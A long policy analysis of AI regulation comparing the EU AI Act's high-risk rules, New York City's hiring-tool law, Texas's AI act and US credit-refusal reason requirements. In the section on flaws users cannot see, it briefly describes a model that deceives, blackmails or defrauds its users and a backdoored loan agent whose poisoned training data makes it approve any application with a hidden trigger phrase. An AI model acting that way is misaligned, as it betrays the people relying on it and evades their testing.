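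This works well when one firm sells three modules as a package. It is harder to apply when the bank connects general components from three unrelated firms, none of which intended to make a lending tool. The bank would probably be the provider, since it built the combined system and put it into use, but it knows the least about how the components work.

A similar problem arises when a simple formula replaces AI in the last step. An AI tool could extract 20 figures from an application and pass them to a spreadsheet that rejects any applicant below a fixed score. The spreadsheet is not an AI system. The tool should still be high-risk under the draft, because its output shapes an individual decision, but its seller may not know that the spreadsheet exists.

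### Why the rules start in 2027 and 2028

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Accounts differ on the date of the Digital Omnibus, partly because several bodies acted within a few weeks. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives 16 June for the Parliament's position, 29 June for the Council's decision, and 8 July for the regulation. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the August 2026 deadline, as the law firm Steptoe also reports.

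The main reason for the delay was that the standards for complying with the law were not ready. A law of this kind states requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. A system that meets those standards is presumed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, by April 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one.

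Without standards, a small firm would have to work out what the law requires and hope that the authorities agreed. The European Parliament and Council also cite delays in issuing guidance and setting up national authorities, and they concluded that keeping the original date risked raising compliance costs significantly. The argument is reasonable, but the postponement leaves people who face automated hiring or lending without these protections for 16 more months, and the Commission's lateness was part of the cause.

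In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards, with the dates in 2027 and 2028 as a backstop. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, which give firms certainty, but standards may still be missing in December 2027. The rules would then apply anyway unless the legislators postponed them again.

The delay also gave sellers more time to qualify for the grace period that exempts systems already on the market. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that the exemption applies to a type and model of system. If a provider has lawfully put one unit on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the exemption has no end date for systems sold to private buyers.

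An exemption that lasts only while a system stays unchanged suits a medical scanner that a factory produces in the same form for ten years. AI software changes much more often. To keep the exemption, a firm would have to leave its lending agent on an ageing model while competitors upgraded theirs. Most sellers will therefore lose the exemption as they update their products. It could last for simple scoring systems that banks rarely alter, including old ones that nobody has tested for bias.

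### How many systems are high-risk, and what compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the act in 2021, it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tested this estimate by classifying 106 AI systems used in companies under the versions of the act then under negotiation. It found 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been from 18% to 58%.

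The sample was not random, so the figures are weak evidence about AI systems in general. The negotiators also added or rewrote parts of the test afterwards, including the four exceptions, which would have moved some systems out of the high-risk group. The 40% is more informative than the 18%, because if specialists with time to study each system could not classify two in five, a small firm working alone would have struggled. Most of the doubtful cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. The draft guidelines give examples for all of these, so a repeat of the exercise would probably leave fewer systems unclear, though how many fewer is unknown.

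Estimates of the compliance cost have risen. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical €170,000 high-risk system would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, which would be 14% to 24% of the same price. The two estimates may not cover the same items, so the increase could partly reflect a broader count.

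A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. A large medical-device maker already has one and can extend it, but a start-up with a single hiring tool has to bear the whole cost for that one tool. The Digital Omnibus gives some relief by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger ones. It also lets small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality system that was previously open only to the smallest.

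Compliance costs also give sellers a strong reason to call their tools preparatory, since doing so can save tens of thousands of euros, or six figures for a first system. Clear standards would make honest compliance cheaper, so the lack of them may make the trigger less effective as well as delay it.

### Intended use in American medical-device law

US law has classified medical products by intended use for decades, and its record helps in judging whether the EU's approach can work. Under the federal statute, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention objectively, from labels, advertising, statements by the firm's representatives, the product's design, and the circumstances of its sale. In 2021 the FDA amended its rule to clarify that a product does not gain a new intended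 use just because the firm knows doctors use it for that purpose.

The Commission's draft is stricter on broad products than US device law, at least on paper. In the United States, the maker of a general chatbot that avoids medical claims can usually stay outside device law even though many people describe their symptoms to it. Under the Commission's reading, a provider that markets a system for everything must exclude the listed uses to avoid responsibility for them.

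FDA practice shows how hard disclaimers are to police. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose fitness band estimated the wearer's blood pressure. WHOOP described the feature as a wellness tool, not a medical one, but the FDA said the disclaimer did not change the intended use because estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on wellness products, and firms may now offer some such estimates if they make no medical claims. A feature's regulatory status can therefore change without any change in the software, and after decades of practice the FDA still has to decide how far a product's function outweighs the seller's description.

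American law treats human involvement in nearly the opposite way from the Commission. Since 2016 the statute has excluded some clinical decision support software from device law. To qualify, the software must serve health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A tool that suggests a drug to a doctor and shows its reasons can therefore fall outside device law, whereas the loan agent remains high-risk in the EU however well it explains its reasoning to the loan officer.

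The American exclusion rewards firms for making their software explainable, but it relies on busy doctors to read the reasons. The Commission's rule does not rely on this, but it gives providers less reason to support real review beyond what the oversight requirement demands. A doctor is also better placed to reject a bad drug suggestion than a loan officer is to reject a score built from hundreds of variables, so each rule may suit its own field.

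The larger difference is that the FDA itself reviews most medium-risk and high-risk devices before sale, while exempting most low-risk ones. This makes the firm's own statement of purpose less dangerous, because for most of the riskier products an official reads it together with the evidence. Review also slows changes, which is a serious problem for software that its maker retrains often.

In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, under what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan contains a description of the changes the firm expects to make, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the firm can make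 those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It could release a retrained version under the plan only if that version still found at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set.

The EU act makes a similar allowance for modifications that a provider planned for in its original assessment. For the loan agent, however, the software firm would both write and accept the plan. It could draft one broad enough to cover replacing the underlying model, and no outsider would read it unless an authority asked for the file.

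## Rules that attach to the organisation using AI

A seller can say what its product is for, but it rarely sees how each customer uses it. Suppose a museum and a retail chain license the same tool for ranking CVs, and each receives 1,000 applications. The tool marks people down for career breaks, which puts 40 strong candidates in the bottom half of each list. The museum's staff read every application and use the ranking only to decide the reading order, so their 40 wait a few days longer. The chain automatically rejects everyone outside the top 100, including its 40, before anyone reads their CVs.

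In this example, one system has two deployments, and only one of them does serious harm. The vendor may not know that the chain rejects people automatically. Rules that regulate deployments therefore put duties on the organisation that uses the AI. The EU, New York City and Texas have written such rules in very different ways.

### Deployer duties in the EU

In the EU, providers classify their AI systems, and organisations that deploy a high-risk system then have duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article in its current form.

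The bank in the loan example must follow the software firm's instructions for the agent. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the agent's purpose. It must keep the agent's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. A public body may only use high-risk systems that are in the EU database.

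The bank must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. EU law distinguishes careful loan officers from careless ones through this requirement, but only loosely. An officer who handles 160 files in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. Article 26 sets no minimum time per file, so an authority would have to argue that three minutes falls short of the "necessary support".

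Monitoring is probably the most useful duty, because it gives providers and regulators information they otherwise lack. If the bank has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and promptly tell the software firm and the national authority. However, a financial institution fulfils the basic monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules in EU financial services law, which its supervisors already enforce.

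### Fundamental-rights impact assessments

Before using a system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Article 27 gives this duty to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge individuals' creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. The bank must therefore write an assessment. Hiring is also a listed high-risk use, but the retail chain does not have to write one because it is a private employer that provides no public service.

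The assessment has six parts:

- how the bank will use the agent in its lending process;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the agent is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those groups could suffer, given what the provider has disclosed;
- how staff will oversee the agent;
- what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

A useful answer to the fourth part might be that the agent misreads irregular income and so refuses too many self-employed applicants. A lender with many self-employed customers would think of this, though the software firm might not.

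The bank must send the results to the national authority using a template from the AI Office. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve them, and it sets no level of risk at which the bank must abandon its plan. The duty applies to the first use, and the bank updates the assessment when it considers that something has changed. In similar cases the bank may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. That saves work, but a provider can't describe a lending process it has never seen, and deployers were given the duty because they have that knowledge.

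The Digital Omnibus made the fundamental rights impact assessment easier for the many deployers who already have to write a data protection impact assessment, because they may now cross-refer to that document or copy in the relevant parts. Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, counts these "greater allowances" among the significant changes for deployers. The penalty for skipping the fundamental rights assessment, which Article 27 requires, is uncertain. As enacted in 2024, the act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover includes Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty is left to national law.

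Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the act identifies and argue that AI's effects go beyond them. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), which draws on interviews with developers, sellers and users, that the act's broad definitions could create loopholes. An organisation that used a loophole to treat its system as low-risk would not have to write an assessment.

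Deployers' and providers' duties for the listed uses start in December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well organisations will comply. New York City has had a law on deployers since 2023, and there is evidence on how it has worked.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city unless they have had it audited for bias and told candidates about it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that all the duties fall on the employer or agency, and none on the vendor.

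An independent auditor must examine the tool every year. The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 105 of 300 women, the rates are 50% and 35%, and the ratio for women is 0.70. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race, and may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data.

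The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, though a general notice on its careers page is enough. It doesn't have to offer another way of applying unless some other law requires one.

The law also does not require an employer to act on a bad result, so the employer in the example could go on using the tool. It would, however, have to publish evidence that a rejected woman could use against it, because American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination.

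Whether the law applies depends on how the employer uses the tool. The tool must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the city's rules recognise only three ways of doing so:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached from other factors, including human judgement.

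This test correctly separates the museum from the retail chain, which no test of the software could do. It works less well for employers in between. The law applies if a hospital bases 40% of each applicant's score on the tool and 30% each on an interview and a written test. If the hospital changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer applies, though the software is the same and most of the same people would be hired. Applicants can't see the weights in either case.

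### What happened in New York

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, sent their notices by email, or posted an audit where the students could not find it. Others had decided that the law did not apply to them, and the city had no procedure for challenging that decision. The study's term for this is "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample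 consisted mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it shows little about warehouses or restaurants, but employers there seem unlikely to be more forthcoming.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that standard. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This makes financial sense because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination suit can cost far more.

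The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline about these tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

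The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing, which are more likely to have violations.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found it does, which would mean the department was not legally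 required to wait for complaints.

Enforcement may now get tougher. Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over the department in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new division for data analysis, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. In October Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

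More staff can route calls properly and read audits more carefully, but they will still struggle to find an employer like the hospital, because the weights that exempt it from the law appear only in its own files. A modest amendment would help by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement of why the law does or does not apply. The EU already requires something similar of providers that claim an exception from high-risk status.

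### Texas: from impact assessments to intent

Until mid-March 2025, Texas legislators seriously considered a much broader law, House Bill 1709. It covered developers, distributors and users of AI, except users that qualified as small businesses. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, all of them would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments whenever a system made decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to, or terms for, things like jobs, banking, insurance, health care or education. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states proposed the same basic framework, which resembles Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed.

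The legislature instead passed House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids private companies to develop or deploy AI with certain aims, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate. The act does not require private companies to write impact assessments.

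Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Fines range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot. Federally insured banks count as complying with the discrimination rule if they follow banking law, so the rule would add no duties for the bank in the loan example.

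The Texas act is close to what Ball calls a conduct rule, since most of the acts it forbids were already illegal. It costs honest companies almost nothing and avoids New York's problem of employers deciding whether a paperwork duty applies to them. But it does little about careless harm. The retail chain didn't mean to reject people with career breaks. Even if most of those people were women, the chain would not be liable under the Texas act without evidence that it wanted that result. It might be liable under federal employment law, but a rejected applicant would first have to suspect a problem, and the Texas act doesn't require private employers to tell applicants that software ranked them.

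After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can demand information from a company, including the system's purpose, the data it uses, its outputs and how the company monitors it. This would help a victim who already knew enough to complain.

### The case for regulating use

The designs differ a great deal, but their supporters share the argument that risk depends on how AI is used. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out that one general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help choose tenants, where the dangers are, respectively, unsuitable content, invented citations and discrimination. A model-level rule that covers all three uses can refer only to what they have in common, which is mostly technical properties like size and computing power. It therefore addresses the dangers of each use only superficially.

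Testing also works better once someone has specified the task. An evaluator can compare a loan agent's recommendations with the repayment records of past borrowers, run the test only on the kind of application the bank receives, and expect another evaluator to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single correct output to test against, and its scores on general benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well it performs in lending.

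Finally, many uses of AI already have a regulator. Employment, credit, housing and public benefits all had rules before language models existed, and the officials who enforce them know how to recognise an unfair refusal. Those rules can apply whether a model, a spreadsheet or a clerk produced the refusal. Laws that apply only to AI lose part of this advantage. New York's law, for example, covers a tool only if computer-based techniques identify its inputs and their relative importance, so it does not cover a rejection rule that a manager wrote by hand.

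American bank supervision is the best-established example of a sector approach. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, which could cover simple credit scores as well as machine learning. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, to have people independent of the developers challenge each one, and to compare predictions with outcomes after a model went into use. Banks also had to validate models they bought from vendors.

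The approach avoids much of New York's enforcement problem, because examiners visit banks regularly and can ask for the inventory, so a bank can't simply stay silent. But it depends on a permanent corps of examiners, which no city agency has for employers, and the public sees almost none of the results. The revised guidance that federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 also appears to exclude generative and agentic AI. If so, the loan agent could get less scrutiny under the guidance than the statistical scorecard it replaced.

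### The burden on ordinary users

Critics answer that a loosely drafted rule on use reaches almost everyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example from HB 1709, which treated anything that could materially affect access to a job as a decision. If a business advertised a vacancy on social media, the platform's algorithm would determine who saw the advert and so who could apply. On a literal reading, the business would have to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for using social media. The same could be true if it used a language model to draft the job description.

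The advertiser in their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted as a user, but the point holds for any larger employer. They also worry that if each use needs a formal assessment, senior managers will decide which uses to allow, whereas general-purpose technologies tend to spread best when employees experiment. A firm that only uses a system would also have to answer technical questions about it that experts find hard.

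One reply is that the drafting is at fault. New York's department says that its law covers only the assessment of people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion, not outreach or invitations to apply. That limit excludes the social-media example. The table compares how the laws would treat four uses.

| Use of AI in hiring | HB 1709, read literally | New York City | EU high-risk list |
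|---|---|---|---|
| A platform chooses who sees a job advert | Yes | No | Yes, if the system is meant to target job adverts |
| A language model drafts the job description | Plausibly | No | Probably not |
| A tool supplies 40% of an applicant's score, more than any other factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tool supplies 30% and the interview 35% | Yes | No | Yes |

The reply about drafting is good but incomplete. The EU lists targeted job adverts deliberately, because an algorithm that shows engineering jobs mainly to men can exclude women before anyone applies. Legislators who care about that harm would want to cover adverts. The better criticism of HB 1709 is that it also required the paperwork from an advertiser that can't see or change the algorithm, when the platform could do both.

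New York's narrow definition excludes the firm that posts an advert, but it also lets the hospital avoid the law by shifting ten percentage points of weight. A broader definition would cover the hospital, but also many harmless uses. A law could require only a notice for most tools that score people and an audit where the score matters most, much as a compute threshold works better as a first filter than as the whole test.

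### Flaws that users cannot see

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection is that an organisation using a model has little chance of noticing some of the dangers that concern them most. These dangers, such as a model that deceives the people who rely on it, would arise during training. A rule that makes the user responsible is misdirected if the danger is that a system might blackmail or defraud that user.

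Whether the organisation using an AI system can detect a flaw that arose in training depends on the flaw. A hiring tool's bias against women also arises in training, but New York's auditors can detect it by counting whom the tool selects, without examining the model itself. Testing can miss a rare or hidden flaw. Suppose someone has planted text in a model's training data so that a bank's loan agent approves any application containing a certain phrase. The bank tests the agent on 10,000 past applications, none of which contains the phrase. The agent passes, as it would on 100,000 applications without the phrase. A diligent bank would have met its duties and still missed the flaw.

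The objection is therefore strong for the frontier risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, but they expressly leave aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. Deployers also have trouble fixing the flaws they do find. The bank can stop using the agent and report the problem to the software firm, as Article 26 requires, but it can't retrain the model. In this case the software firm can't either, so it has to ask the model company.

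## Credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

A bank could meet every duty that Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives deployers without telling applicants why it refused them credit. American lenders must explain individual refusals whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to make lenders give reasons for adverse actions, meaning refusals of credit or certain unfavourable changes to credit that a customer already has.

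Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). Congress also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their finances or correct mistakes in their records.

### What the lender must tell the applicant

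The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision once it has the information it normally considers. If the lender refuses credit, it must send the applicant, in writing, either the specific reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to them. An applicant who gets only the statement has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to answer, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

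The lender must give its principal reasons. Under the CFPB's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender relied on a credit score, it may name only factors in that score. It may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see why it matters. The bureau sets no number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

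Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgement. If the applicant fails on the score, the reasons given for the refusal must come from the score. If the applicant passes but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses after further review, the reasons must come from both. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy as a reason.

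The duty to give reasons applies whatever technology the lender uses. The EU AI Act does not cover the bank's rule refusing everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, but in the United States the bank has to tell each person it refuses under that rule that debt was the reason. Regulation B also covers business borrowers, with some differences in procedure, whereas the EU's high-risk list leaves them out. Later law has built on the same unit, the decision. Colorado's AI law accepts the federal credit notices, and the EU's Court of Justice has treated a credit score as a decision in itself.

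A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers information from outside the bank, such as a credit bureau's report. It also applies to insurance and employment, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. A lender that relied on such a report must tell the applicant so. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

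Disclosing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy ECOA. An applicant's score might be low mainly because their credit file is short, while the bank refused the loan because of one missed mortgage payment. The bank has to tell the applicant both reasons.

### A refused applicant on a scorecard

Lenders traditionally make credit decisions with a scorecard, which awards points for each factor in an application and adds them up. Suppose a lender uses six factors and a cut-off of 600, and it refuses an applicant who scores 560. To rank the reasons for the refusal, the lender needs baseline scores to compare with the applicant's score on each factor. Under the CFPB's interpretation, it may use the average points of applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or those of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

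| Factor | This applicant | Average, just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 110 | 145 | 35 | 150 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 80 | 105 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 75 | 90 | 15 | 85 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 70 | 80 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| Use of existing credit limits | 90 | 95 | 5 | 135 | 45 |
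| Debt payments relative to income | 135 | 90 | −45 | 95 | −40 |
| Total | 560 | 605 | 45 | 650 | 90 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, the four main reasons for the refusal are payment record, length of credit history, recent applications and time in the job. Use of credit limits comes fifth, so the lender leaves it out. If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, use of credit limits comes first and recent applications drop out of the top four. The lender could lawfully send either list.

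The choice can matter a great deal to the applicant. Suppose the scorecard gives 140 points to anyone who uses less than a tenth of their credit limits. The applicant would gain 50 points by paying down card balances and reach 610, enough for approval. This is the fastest way to get a loan, because a payment record or a credit history takes years to improve, but it appears on only one of the two lists.

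### When factors interact

On a scorecard, the points for one factor do not depend on the others, so the arithmetic is simple once the lender has chosen a baseline. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor often depends on the others. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a model that gives the same points but deducts another 40 from anyone who has both a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits. The applicant's score falls to 520. The average applicant who just passed does not incur the deduction, so the lender has to decide which factor to attribute it to.

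*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed using Shapley values, a method from game theory, to explain why an applicant was refused. The lender starts with a reference profile, here the average of applicants who just passed, and switches its factors one by one to the refused applicant's values. It repeats this in every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that factor switches.

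If credit history switches before use of limits, history lowers the score by 25 points and use of limits lowers it by 5 + 40 = 45. In the opposite order, use of limits lowers it by 5 and history by 65. The averages are 45 for history and 25 for use of limits, so each average includes half of the 40-point deduction. On the original scorecard, every order would give the same result, and the Shapley values would equal the points lost in the table.

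The lender could also ask how many points the applicant would gain by changing one factor to its reference value and leaving the rest alone:

| Factor | Shapley value | Gain from changing this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 45 | 65 |
| Payment record | 35 | 35 |
| Use of existing credit limits | 25 | 45 |
| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 10 |

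A lender that gives two reasons would name credit history and payment record under the Shapley method, but credit history and use of credit limits under the other method. Shanklin and colleagues construct a worse case, in which a two-reason notice omits both interacting factors, although correcting either one would help the applicant more than correcting anything the lender named.

Changing one factor at a time also has a flaw. If the model deducted the 40 points from anyone with either a short history or heavy use of limits, an applicant with both would still lose the points after fixing one, so the method would attribute the deduction to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither the rules nor their purposes settle how to divide a joint effect. But they think the rules favour a baseline close to the cut-off, since the applicant needs to know what separated them from approval.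 Wells Fargo's illustration used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

### How often the reasons change

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how the choice of comparison group affects the reasons for refusal, using a simulation in which they knew each applicant's true risk of default. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the same group but replacing the fitted model with the true risks changed it for only about 7%.

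One applicant, chosen as an extreme case, had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their credit limit. In the comparison with the random group, the overdue account more than explained the gap in scores, and card use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group also had an overdue account, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card use became the main reason for the gap.

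The choice of model also affects the reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models on 20 datasets using SHAP, the most common way to compute Shapley values. In 76.8% of the pairs of models that made equivalent predictions, the models differed on at least one of the three most important features, and in 8% of pairs they had none of the three in common. A bank choosing between two equally good models may therefore also be choosing which reasons its applicants will receive.

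Even one model can produce different reasons for the same person, because SHAP software often estimates SHAP values from a random sample of other cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives a credit example in which the model confidently predicted a bad outcome, but repeated runs of the same calculation produced lists of the top three features with no overlap. A lender can avoid this problem by grouping related features and calculating the values exactly. With six groups, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's study, this takes 64 runs of the model for each comparison applicant.

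These lists of reasons can all be true, since each can be a correct answer to a slightly different question. But a lender with several defensible lists can pick the one least likely to cause a complaint. Examiners could limit this by requiring the lender to record its method and baseline before it refuses anyone.

### The circulars and the changes to Regulation B

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex algorithms such as machine learning. A lender therefore cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if it cannot find out why the model refused them.

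Circular 2023-03 covers the sample forms that come with Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusing credit. The bureau warned lenders not to tick the closest reason when the real one was missing from the form. For example, if a lender used a model and refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be accurate enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts them among 67 documents withdrawn that day and advises lawyers on how to keep using them in lawsuits. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the bureau's position as being that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens.

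The withdrawn circulars only interpreted the law. The statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. But lenders no longer have the circulars' clear warning, and they may reasonably expect less federal enforcement.

The bureau made a larger change on 22 April 2026, when it published a rule amending Regulation B that took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the rule effectively ends disparate-impact liability under ECOA. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, focusing it on statements of intent to discriminate. It practically prevents for-profit lenders from offering special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

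Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree that ECOA never covered disparate impact. The duty to give reasons is unchanged, but exposing discrimination now depends more on it, and it does this poorly.

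### How authorities and applicants enforce the duty

The main strength of regulating individual decisions is that each refusal leaves a record. A lender must normally keep a consumer's application and the related notice for 25 months. An examiner can take 50 refusals, run each application through the lender's model again, and check whether the results support the reasons given in the notices.

A person who completes a loan application and hears nothing for 30 days has good evidence of a violation, whereas silence is not informative under New York City's hiring law.

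Applicants can also sue to recover their losses, their lawyers' fees and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Congress raised the time limit for suing from two years to five, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). Lenders must keep records for only 25 months, so an applicant who waits may find that the lender has lawfully destroyed the evidence.

In *Jochum v. Pico Credit*, a couple who had been refused credit sought damages over the written statement of reasons. The trial court ruled for the lender without a trial, and Judge Tate wrote the majority opinion on appeal. According to lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke, more recent suits have concerned credit card companies that cut customers' limits or closed their accounts.

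Private suits work best against missing or vague notices, because applicants can see those defects themselves. Applicants can rarely tell when a specific reason is wrong. To prove it, they would need the lender's model and someone who can run it, and few would pay for that over a refused credit card. The accuracy of the reasons therefore depends mostly on public authorities.

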